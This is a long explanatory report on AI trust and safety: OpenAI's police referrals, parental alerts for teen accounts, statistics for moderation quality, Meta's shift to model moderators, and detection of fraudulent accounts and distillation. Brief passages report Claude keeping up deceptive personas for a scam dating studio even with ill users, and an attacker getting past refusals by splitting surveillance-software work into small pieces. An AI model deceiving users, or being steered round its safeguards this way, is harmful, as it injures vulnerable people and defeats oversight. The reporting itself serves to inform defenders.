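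### From 30 referrals a year to 200 in a quarter

The Journal also reported that in the summer of 2025, staff from investigations, operations, policy and legal met to go through about ten cases and decide when to call the police. Mint, relaying that report, wrote that OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year. The investigators wanted to refer far more, while the legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly in line with Altman's views.

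OpenAI made different decisions in two similar cases. It contacted the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting with ChatGPT, but not about a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his classmates for hours and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. The employees knew of no violence by the Texas teenager since then. That doesn't prove the leaders' decision was right, because a dangerous person may also go months or years without acting, as Van Rootselaar did for eight months.

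On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. That is a rate of over 800 a year, at least 27 times the highest figure the Journal gave. The Journal's figure comes from anonymous sources and may not count quite the same thing, but a difference in counting would not easily explain so large a gap. The looser criteria probably account for much of it, and the rest could come from more users, better classifiers, more violent conversations or more caution after the lawsuits.

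The new figure is still small. It amounts to about one referral in three months for every 4.5 million users, out of more than 900 million.

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), published on the trade site PPC Land, notes that OpenAI did not disclose which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned a particular victim, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without outcomes, readers cannot tell how many referrals stopped attacks and how many only frightened families. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as support.

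One case concerned a farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his young son and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man was detained for 54 days, then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a defect, because the same words can mean different things depending on whether the user was answering a question, continuing a story or proposing a plan.

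The other was a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. It appears to be the one described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026), in which OpenAI reported a man's threats to kill a former girlfriend, the FBI alerted local authorities and police arrested him. Both cases are plausible successes, but a company choosing two examples out of 200 would naturally choose strong ones.

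It would help much more to know the share of referrals that the police found to be serious and the number of attackers whose conversations OpenAI had reviewed and not referred. The first is the precision of the whole procedure, and measuring it depends on police forces reporting back. OpenAI could work out the second itself by searching its records after each attack, as it did after Tumbler Ridge.

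OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. The report is meant to explain how the company detects, investigates and responds to threats, and to include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referral counts by country, numbers of bans or error rates. Because the period covered begins after the criteria changed, readers will not be able to see the effect of the change unless OpenAI adds older figures.

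### Where to set the threshold

Supporters of a lower threshold for escalation argue that some attackers reveal themselves early. Tumbler Ridge is the clearest example, but the Southport Inquiry also received a list of more than 30 mass-casualty cases, with over 70 deaths in total, in which attackers had used AI systems. Fishman replied that ChatGPT unsurprisingly appeared often on the list because it is by far the most widely used chatbot. Many of these attackers may never have triggered a flag, so the list doesn't show how many reviewers would have caught if they had been more willing to escalate.

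A referral also lets the police add what they already know. An assessor at OpenAI who is 5% sure that a user is dangerous can do little to become more certain, but a local officer may know that the same person has threatened a teacher or owns a gun.

The main argument against a lower threshold is that most people who write about violence never commit any, so the added referrals would mainly be of harmless people, who can be seriously harmed as a result. OpenAI has pointed to the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family. A mistaken referral could be far worse in a country with a brutal police force, which is one reason to want the figures by country.

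Privacy matters for safety as well as for its own sake. Someone troubled by violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before telling a doctor, and the chatbot can then urge them to get help. If they expect the police to read the conversation, they may say nothing. It is hard to know how often people stay silent for this reason, because they leave no conversation to count.

The volume of referrals is a weaker objection than it looks. YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry that reporting all the hate speech it removes would leave the police "inundated" (LBC, *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*). He was probably right, because YouTube removes huge quantities of it every day. But 800 referrals a year, spread over many countries, is a small load for the police. Even the "thousands" in the families' lawsuit would be few next to the roughly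 700 child-abuse reports that OpenAI already files each day.

The Southport case is a warning against expecting too much from referrals, which help only if the people who receive them act. The killer had been referred three times to Prevent, the UK's counter-extremism programme, and the inquiry's first phase concluded that he could and should have been stopped.

On balance, OpenAI's old threshold looks too strict. When several trained reviewers who have read the conversations want to call the police, their concern is evidence, and a rule shouldn't let managers dismiss it because the user has not named a date. This doesn't mean every violent fantasy should be reported to the police. When OpenAI dealt with Van Rootselaar's account, it had few options between banning it and calling the RCMP. Some of the measures it has added since, such as alerts to parents, provide intermediate options.

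### Proposed duties to report

OpenAI makes these referrals at its own discretion in most places, except those involving child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's child-safety report for early 2025 explains that US law requires online companies to report this material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know of it, and that the center reviews the reports and sends them on to the police. Threats of violence have no equivalent clearing house, though the FBI informally filled that role in the Brazilian and Florida cases.

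The lawsuits ask a court to recognise a duty to warn. Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, an analysis for organisations that use AI, points out that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. California has imposed a similar duty on psychotherapists since the Tarasoff case of 1976, in which a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman and then did so. The duty is more reasonable for a therapist, who knows the patient and is trained to judge him, than for a company reading a stranger's messages. But OpenAI chose to look for violent users, had people assess this user and concluded that she was dangerous enough to ban.

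British Columbia has also asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies answerable for crimes arising from their technology, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. This differs from requiring them to report users. The province's government changed hands in November. The departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, called on the incoming premier to continue both the lawsuit and the push for a change in the law, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

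Under Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities, even if the crime is only likely to happen. The threat need not be imminent. It is less clear whether the article covers private conversations with a chatbot, because it applies to services that store users' content for them and the European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

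A legal duty to report would take the decision away from managers who may worry about publicity or losing users. It could also make companies report too much, because they would be penalized for failing to report but usually not for reporting a harmless person. If the duty applied only to conversations its staff had seen, a company could also review fewer of them. A good law would have to deal with both problems, for instance by requiring companies to publish how their referrals turned out.

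### Self-harm

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. The April 2026 procedure likewise reserves police referrals for harm to others. When users may hurt themselves, ChatGPT instead gives them local crisis resources, encourages them to contact professionals or people they trust, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help.

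There is a good reason for this beyond privacy. Police can protect the intended victim when one person threatens another, but when the user is the person at risk, an armed officer at the door may be the greatest danger, as it was for Alex Taylor. Al-Sibai likewise writes that police wellness checks often do more harm than good because most officers have no proper training for such situations.

But the risks of self-harm and of violence to others often occur together. Van Rootselaar talked to ChatGPT about both suicide and murder, and Taylor threatened others while in crisis himself. A reviewer who classifies such a case as self-harm might not warn anyone else.

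In April, OpenAI said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom the company would notify if the user seemed to need support. It introduced parental controls for teenagers in autumn 2025. A parent links an account to the teenager's and may get an email, text message or phone notification if software and then human reviewers find signs of acute distress. The parent cannot read the conversation. Since July 2026 the alerts have also covered violence, and OpenAI developed that part with Moonshot, a group that works to prevent online violence, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *ChatGPT'de şiddet ihlaline karşı OpenAI'dan ebeveynlere erken uyarı*. The extension came more than a year after Van Rootselaar, who had told ChatGPT that she was a minor, lost her first account.

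OpenAI now notifies parents when it closes a teenager's linked account over violence. It is working on a similar alert for temporary suspensions, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, a French article that translates much of the October announcement.

When OpenAI launched a separate version called ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, said that full-time employees review all flagged content before a parent gets an alert, and that the company aims to send the alert within an hour (Engadget, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Human review keeps parents from being alarmed by a teenager's dark joke or school essay, but it also delays the alert until a reviewer gets to the conversation.

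### Tests of the alerts

In October 2025, a journalist who tried the new controls as a parent received an alert about a dangerous conversation 24 hours after it took place, according to *ChatGPT*, an article on the Greek news site LiFO. He also got around the controls in five minutes.

A year later Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children and technology, published a much larger test. Its Youth AI Safety Institute, which the OpenAI Foundation partly funds, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of the teen version of ChatGPT. To test the parent alerts, researchers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked them to parent accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert during these sessions, according to IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026).

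One of the messages that raised no alert came from a supposed teenager who had hurt themselves before and now wanted to go further. Education Week's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026) lists another, in which the tester wrote that if ChatGPT contacted "my dad he will def kill me". That could be ordinary teenage exaggeration or a sign of abuse at home. If it is abuse, alerting the father might be the worst possible response, so a missing alert is not always a failure. A reviewer would need someone else to contact.

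OpenAI objected to the method, telling Common Sense after the testing that a parent account must be linked for three hours before alerts can arrive. A spokesperson said that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active, and the company also mentioned a possible technical fault. Common Sense answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and some had not, but none had produced a timely alert, according to Geo News (2026).

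OpenAI's objection weakens the test, since an account inside the three-hour window could not have passed, but it does not explain the results for accounts outside the window. The delay is also a flaw in the product if parents do not know about it, because a parent may well link the accounts on the day something has frightened them.

The researchers got four alerts in their wider testing, three about suicide or self-harm and one about an eating disorder. All came from accounts with weeks of conversation on sensitive subjects. This suggests that the system or its reviewers may wait for a pattern before alerting anyone, though four alerts are too few to be sure. Waiting would reduce false alarms, which are common when screening for rare events, but it would miss a teenager whose first message about suicide is also the most urgent.

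The test measured only whether an alert arrived, so it could not show whether the classifier had missed the messages, a reviewer had dismissed them, or the flags were still waiting in a queue. OpenAI could find out from its records, and each problem would need a different fix.

Common Sense also tested how ChatGPT itself responds to teenagers in trouble, using 390 mental health prompts. Three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. The chatbot gave a hotline number for 33% of these before the teen version launched and 23% afterwards. It recommended a particular kind of medical or mental health professional in 68% of cases before and 58% after. Some answers improved. The teen version refused to name a minimum number of calories and recognised the physical danger signs of an eating disorder, and the head of the institute said its crisis replies were generally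 shorter and better in substance, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

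## How the quality of answers and of moderation decisions is measured

A company can use quality assurance to measure how often its software and reviewers make the right decision, which an outside test like Common Sense Media's cannot show. The process is much the same for teams that moderate posts and teams that improve a chatbot's answers.

### Sampling and scoring

Staff draw a random sample of recent decisions, and a checker decides each case again from the written guidelines, ideally without knowing the original decision. A second checker independently does the same for part of the sample. When the two disagree, a more experienced colleague settles the case and looks for the cause, which is often in the guidelines. For example, the guidelines may forbid threats without mentioning song lyrics, so one checker would remove a violent line from a rap song and another would leave it up. The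 team then adds a rule about lyrics, explains it to the reviewers and draws a new sample to see whether they now agree.

The sample has to be large enough that luck doesn't decide the result. The number of items needed, n, is

n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the error rate the team expects, e is the margin of error it will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate an error rate of about 2% to within half a percentage point, the team needs 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005², or about 3,000 items.

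The formula does not include the total number of decisions, so 3,000 items are enough whether the company makes a million decisions a day or a hundred million. But halving the margin of error takes four times as many items, and getting an equally precise figure for each of 50 languages takes about 150,000.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes an estimate of the share of posts it acted against that really broke its rules. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company makes this estimate by having people relabel a sample of those posts. Because labellers make mistakes, Meta may give an item to two people and use a third to break ties.

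Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives precision, the share of removals that were correct, as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one in ten removals was a mistake. It also gives the mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people posted, a figure that is so small mainly because Meta removes very little of what people post. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* puts the mistakes at more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months, which is more than half a million a day in total.

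### How far two reviewers agree

Two checkers can agree on almost every decision and still be unreliable. Suppose each flags 50 of the same 1,000 posts, with 25 posts flagged by both. They both pass 925 posts, so they agree on 950, or 95%. Yet when one flags a post, the other agrees only half the time.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

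Here pₒ is the share of items on which the checkers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged posts at random at their usual rate. Two people who each flag 5% of posts at random would both flag a post 0.25% of the time and both pass it 90.25% of the time, so pₑ is 0.905. If pₒ is 0.95, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

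If the checkers had each flagged half of the posts and still agreed on 95%, kappa would have been 0.90. So outsiders can learn very little from a company's figure of 95% agreement between its reviewers unless the company also reports what share of posts they flagged. Kappa can also mislead when violations are extremely rare, because a few disagreements then lower it sharply. It is therefore best to compare kappas only between samples with a similar share of violations.

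Reviewers can also agree with each other and still be wrong, because they had the same training or because the guidelines contain the mistake. In late 2025 Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose by about half, from between 0.06% and 0.07% to between 0.09% and 0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent rise to better reviewer training and changed workflows, which altered how people labelled the samples.

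### Project Lily

Scoring a chatbot's answer is harder than judging a post, because most mediocre answers break no rule. Contractors rate ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI under the internal name Project Lily, which 404 Media revealed in September 2026. They sometimes read whole conversations. For each conversation, 404 Media reports, a reviewer summarises what the user was trying to do, critiques several versions of ChatGPT's reply and scores them from one to seven.

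The guidelines call for less flattery, fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and a more restrained tone. They also discourage ChatGPT from posing as a person. According to Tom's Hardware, it may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...". Marking down flattery could help reduce the sort of agreement that drew Allan Brooks into his delusion.

One contractor told Cox that the guidelines change often and sometimes contradict each other. If the rules reward a warm tone one month and penalise it the next, careful reviewers will give the same reply different scores, and OpenAI can't tell from the average score whether ChatGPT has changed. Measuring agreement between reviewers on a seven-point scale also requires weighted kappa, which treats a six and a seven as a smaller disagreement than a one and a seven.

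The reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise check facts, so a well-written answer with the wrong dose of a medicine could score highly. Tom's Hardware suggests that at least one other team probably evaluates accuracy. Safety checks are also separate. The scores mostly describe consumers who kept ChatGPT's default setting, because chats are eligible for review by default for Free, Plus and Pro users but not for Enterprise, Business and Education customers.

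### What the reviewers learn about users

The contractors don't see usernames, but they do see a "user memories summary" of the person's earlier use of ChatGPT, which can include personal context and sometimes a location. A model called Privacy Filter removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers before a conversation reaches them. OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that the filter can miss "uncommon identifying information or content with personal significance in context", particularly in short conversations. It might, for instance, remove a phone number but leave in a user's remark that she is the only vet on a small island, which also identifies her.

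Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more than rated email or social media posts that way. Nearly half had nevertheless discussed their health with a chatbot. In some of the conversations 404 Media saw, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote confidential.

OpenAI did not answer directly when 404 Media asked where it had told users that contractors might read their chats. After the article appeared, OpenAI pointed to a help page stating that people may review content to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old. OpenAI then rewrote its instructions for opting out of data collection, and the new text does not mention human readers. Earlier conversations remain eligible for review even after a user opts out. Google's notice to Gemini users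 is plainer. Anthropic reviews chats for model improvement only if the user has turned on the setting that allows it.

The legal question in Europe is whether OpenAI gave users enough notice. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, points to EDPS v SRB, a September 2025 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, before passing the data on, and that this duty depends on whether the organisation itself can identify them. OpenAI can identify its users, so on this reading it makes no difference that a contractor in North America sees no usernames.

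OpenAI's notice is a sentence on a help page, so it informs only the people who look for it, while the default setting enrols everyone else. OpenAI's best defence is that the notice existed long before anyone outside had heard of Project Lily. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. Adding a clear line next to the chat box, like Google's, would take OpenAI little effort.

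### Why misses are rarely known

Meta's precision figure does not count the violations that Meta left up, and even a large sample of unflagged material reveals little about them.

If checkers read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and find no violation, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only violation rates above 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of drawing 3,000 clean conversations would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A service with 10 million conversations a day could therefore still have up to 10,000 violations a day.

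The statistical shortcut for this is the rule of three. If a sample of n items contains no errors, the upper limit is about 3/n. The table applies the rule to the same service, assuming each conversation takes five minutes to read.

| Conversations read, all clean | Highest plausible rate | Possible violations among 10 million | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 250 |
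| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 25,000 |

Companies rarely know how much their classifiers miss, because finding out takes so much reading. The invented service used earlier to explain flagging had 100 real threats a day among 10 million conversations. Reviewers would have to read for about 25,000 hours just to show that its classifier had caught any of them.

Meta's prevalence measure is the nearest thing to a published count of the violating content that moderation misses. It is the share of all views on Facebook or Instagram that went to violating content. Staff label a sample of views, and for some kinds of violation they sample more heavily where they expect to find them, such as in Groups. For the rarest kinds, Meta can give only an upper limit, such as no more than 4 in 10,000 views for terrorist propaganda. Prevalence excludes private conversations on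 Messenger and Instagram, which are the part of Meta's services most like a chatbot.

### Models that grade other models

Companies increasingly have language models label the sample, because people are slow and expensive. Engineers at the image-sharing site Pinterest built a system that has measured prevalence daily for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works and how they check it.

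Pinterest samples posts for labelling according to their views multiplied by a risk score from its moderation software. If two posts have the same number of views, one with ten times the risk score is about ten times as likely to be sampled, and then counts for about a tenth as much in the total. This finds more violations for the same labelling budget without letting the risk scores bias the estimate. Posts with low risk scores keep a small chance of selection, so violations that the software missed can also be found. But each of these posts has a large weight, so one violation among them can make a day's figure jump. When the figure changes suspiciously, human experts check the posts that contributed most to the change.

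The language model receives the images or video frames, the text and the written policy, and returns a label, a reason and its confidence. Before Pinterest uses it for a new policy, the model has to do well enough on a set of examples labelled by policy experts. Pinterest also compares the resulting prevalence figures with the majority verdict of three human labellers, and launches the measure only if the gap is small enough. According to Dobi and colleagues, labelling with the model takes about a fifteenth of the time and costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling, and the decisions are of comparable quality.

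When violations are rare, the grader's false positives matter much more than its misses. If θ is the true prevalence, r the share of violations that the grader catches and f the share of harmless posts that it wrongly labels, the prevalence it measures is

measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ)

If the true prevalence of violations is 0.1%, a grader that catches 90% of violations and mislabels 0.1% of harmless posts would give a measured prevalence of about 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure. A team that knows the share of violations the grader catches (r) and the share of harmless posts it mislabels (f) can correct for this, since the true prevalence is θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f).

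Measuring the false positive rate f takes many labels, however. By the sample-size formula, estimating an f of 0.1% to within half its value requires more than 15,000 harmless posts with reliable human labels. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure internally and applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human labels is large enough to hide a real change.

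Pinterest's experts found that the grader rarely made mistakes on innocent posts. Most of its mistakes involved material close to the policy line, so an inflated figure still reflected something unpleasant that users saw. This is reassuring for a company tracking a trend, but it would be much less so if the same model decided what to remove, because people who post borderline material have the most to lose from its mistakes.

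Labeling fresh samples for every product experiment is too slow and expensive, even with a language model. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) proposes reusing one set of labels. The researchers sort posts into buckets by an existing model's score, then label a sample from each bucket once, for instance with a language model whose instructions experts have reviewed. For each later experiment, they only count the views in each bucket. If violating posts get 2% of views in the top bucket and 0.01% in all the others, an experiment with a tenth of its views in the top bucket has a prevalence of about 0.21%.

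Human judgement now affects the estimate only indirectly. Experts check the instructions that the language model uses to label the sample, and the labelled sample is then used to interpret the scores. If users start posting a new kind of violation that scores low, the estimate will not rise until someone labels a new sample.

Asking a grader for several verdicts on the same item measures only how consistent the grader is with itself, so it cannot replace human labels. It was still a useful precaution in the experiment that tested how well a model could spot unhealthy attachment to chatbots.

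In March 2026 Meta announced that it would also use AI to help measure prevalence, and that its later reports would reflect this. It did not explain in the announcement how people would check the labels. This matters because Meta also uses AI to remove posts. If the models that remove posts and those that estimate what was missed learned from the same decisions, they may miss the same violations.

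### Meta's shift from moderators to models

For years Meta relied on tens of thousands of contract moderators in countries including the United States, India, Spain and the Philippines, according to The Tech Portal. They worked for outside companies such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta (2026) announced in March that it would reduce its use of such firms over the next few years and use language models wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

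The change happened faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, and that Meta wanted them to handle more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The plan could save billions of dollars a year, though Meta denies that cost is the reason for it.

Other outlets reported this story differently. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement of the first half to 2025, while Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report, dates it to 2026. The later date is more likely, since Meta was still describing tests of these models in December 2025. The 90% figure refers only to review requests for certain types of content, though the headline of Hutchinson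 (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents it as a share of staff.

Defending the change, Meta told the Financial Times that in its tests since March the models had made 13% fewer errors than people while finding 10% more real violations. In November it gave the Guardian the same two figures and attributed them to "the latest tests".

Employees have objected twice. In June one insider said that the models were still removing or quietly hiding harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. In November several employees told the Guardian that the change had been a mess and had left "skeleton teams". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that some teams had only two-thirds or half of their former staff. The employees said that the models often misunderstand context, especially in languages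 other than English, and that users now find it harder to reach anyone who can correct a mistake.

### What would test the claim

Meta has not published the method behind its two numbers, so outsiders don't know how it ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included (Infobae, *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error*, 2026).

The claim that the models find 10% more violations with 13% fewer errors could mean that they wrongly remove fewer harmless posts than human reviewers do, or more, depending on what counts as an error. In an invented example, human reviewers see 1,000 violating posts and many harmless ones. They remove 800 of the violations, miss 200 and wrongly remove 80 harmless posts. The models remove 880 violations and miss 120. If only wrongful removals count as errors, the models wrongly remove about 70 harmless posts. If misses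 count too, total errors fall from 280 to about 244, of which about 124 are wrongful removals.

| | Human reviewers | Models, if errors are wrongful removals only | Models, if errors include misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 800 | 880 | 880 |
| Violations missed | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Harmless posts removed | 80 | 70 | 124 |
| Share of removals that were correct | 91% | 93% | 88% |

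In the last column, the models make 13% fewer errors overall but wrongly remove 55% more harmless posts than people did. Meta says the models make fewer mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", which suggests that by "mistakes" it means wrongful removals, but publishing both counts would have settled the question.

An average can also hide rising error rates in particular languages. Suppose 90 of every 100 human errors were in widely used languages and 10 in others. If the models cut the 90 by about a quarter and doubled the 10, the total would still fall by about 13%. Meta's new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones handled about 80 languages. But a system can accept text in a language and still process it poorly, so the employees' complaint about languages and Meta's average could both be true. Publishing error rates by language would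 show whether they are.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". This is a sensible standard, but its value depends on how often those reviewers agree with each other on difficult posts. Retraining changed a prevalence estimate by about half, so labelling choices could easily produce a 13% difference. Meta could publish the reviewers' kappa and confirm that the people and the models judged the same posts, since the models may otherwise have received easier ones.

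Meta's public figures offer some support for its case. By the end of June 2026 precision, the share of removals that were correct, averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Since the third quarter of 2025 it had barely changed on Facebook but had risen from just over 87% on Instagram, while models were taking over much of the work. But Meta does not separate the models' decisions from those of people, and precision can also rise because a company stops removing doubtful posts.

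Counts of outside complaints are weaker evidence. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Infobae points out that these are only the cases one organisation could document, and that they don't prove that each decision was wrong or that AI made it. The count may have risen just because more people had heard of the group.

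The employees also pointed out that a model works so fast that each failure reaches more users, which error rates don't capture. A moderator who misunderstands the rule on lyrics makes mistakes in one queue, but a model that misapplies the rule does so for every song. Ordinary software can fail like this too. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled the number of false positives for what the company called a very brief period.

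### The moderators' pay and health

Moderators' pay and health affect both their accuracy and whether replacing them is a good thing. Dupré recalls that Sama, which employed moderators in Kenya and was Meta's longtime partner in Africa, has been accused of running a "sweatshop" because of low pay and mistreatment. Other Futurism headlines alongside Dupré's article are about contractors who said that working for OpenAI at $2 an hour had scarred them psychologically, and former moderators who sued Facebook over post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators. Project Lily's reviewers earn more than $50 an hour for work that one contractor called largely repetitive. Pay for human judgement in this industry thus varies by a factor of at least 25, and some of the lowest-paid workers have reviewed the most disturbing material.

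Sparing people from graphic content is a serious argument for replacing moderators. Meta lists repetitive reviews of such content among the tasks better suited to technology, and a model that classifies a beheading video spares someone from watching it. But the people spared also lose their income, and so far the layoffs have fallen mainly on outside contractors. Those who stay may have a harder job, because the models handle the routine posts and leave them the difficult ones.

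The same conditions probably make human decisions less consistent. A moderator who has watched violent videos for hours under pressure to keep up is unlikely to apply long guidelines the same way at the end of a shift as at the start, and moderators who leave because of the distress take their experience with them. Some of the errors that Meta's models avoid may therefore come from how the industry organised the human work. A more informative test would add a third group, reviewers with decent pay, psychological support and enough time for each post. Without that group, Meta's figures can show at most that the models do better than its moderators working under these conditions. Meta also trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers, so the models may have learned some of the same mistakes.

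## How providers detect fraudulent accounts and verify identity

Reading conversations helps much less in detecting fraud than reading posts helps moderators judge them, because a request for spreadsheet help looks the same whether it comes from an accountant or from a rival company collecting answers to train its own model (distillation). Investigators therefore rely more on account records, and read conversations to learn what a suspicious account was used for.

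### The main kinds of fraud

Much of the fraud starts with people who cannot get an account honestly. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and OpenAI bars users in Russia. Resellers open accounts under false identities, often with stolen payment cards, and pass their customers' requests through them. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Many of these resellers' customers may only want a coding assistant that they can't buy in their own country.

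Other resellers and hackers use stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a business customer's software to the provider. The account and the company paying for it are genuine. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, who stole a company's AI keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

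Scammers may pay for the accounts they use to deceive others. A studio based in China used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, which had sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps seemed authentic. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, so a reviewer could not have seen the deception or the charges in any single exchange. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, but Claude stayed in character even with users who had disclosed a serious illness.

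Distillation, the largest fraud by volume that Anthropic has described, depends on the same resellers and fake accounts. Another kind of fraud collects money for AI-made material by faking an audience, as happens on music services.

### How investigators link accounts

Closing fake accounts one at a time achieves little, because the people running them open more. Anthropic therefore tries to work out which accounts belong together and which organisation is using them. OpenAI needs to link accounts in a similar way to recognise a banned user who returns. Its system failed to do this with the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

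The most obvious signs that accounts are linked are a shared payment card or network address. Linked accounts may also be active at the same hours or send synchronized requests. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that accounts it traced to the Chinese lab DeepSeek had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was dividing one large job among them. Investigators also use request metadata (the technical details that accompany each message) and share information with other companies that have seen the same people on their services.

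In a large service, a match on any single signal is not enough to link two accounts. A service with n accounts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that two unrelated accounts match on a signal by coincidence once in every million pairs. Comparing every pair would then produce about 500,000 false links. Requiring a match on a second, unrelated signal with the same odds would reduce the expected number to 0.5.

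In practice, however, signals are usually related. Colleagues may share an office network, a company card and working hours without doing anything wrong, and a teacher can cause 300 near-identical prompts by setting an exercise. A link shows only that accounts have something in common, and someone still has to find out what.

The content of prompts can help providers detect coordinated accounts even when no single conversation would give a reviewer reason to act. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with clear reasoning. Thousands of honest users might write something similar, but Anthropic has seen variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all focused on one narrow skill that would be valuable for training a model.

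A limit on each account's activity would not have worked either. According to Anthropic, the Chinese lab Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts during ten days in 2026. That is about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day, as many as a person with a few questions might send.

The same problem affects investigations of other misuse. An Iranian developer of surveillance software used free Claude accounts and presented much of the work as ordinary web development. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller pieces.

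### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each over the whole period, which a programmer using an AI coding tool could plausibly reach in a few weeks or less.

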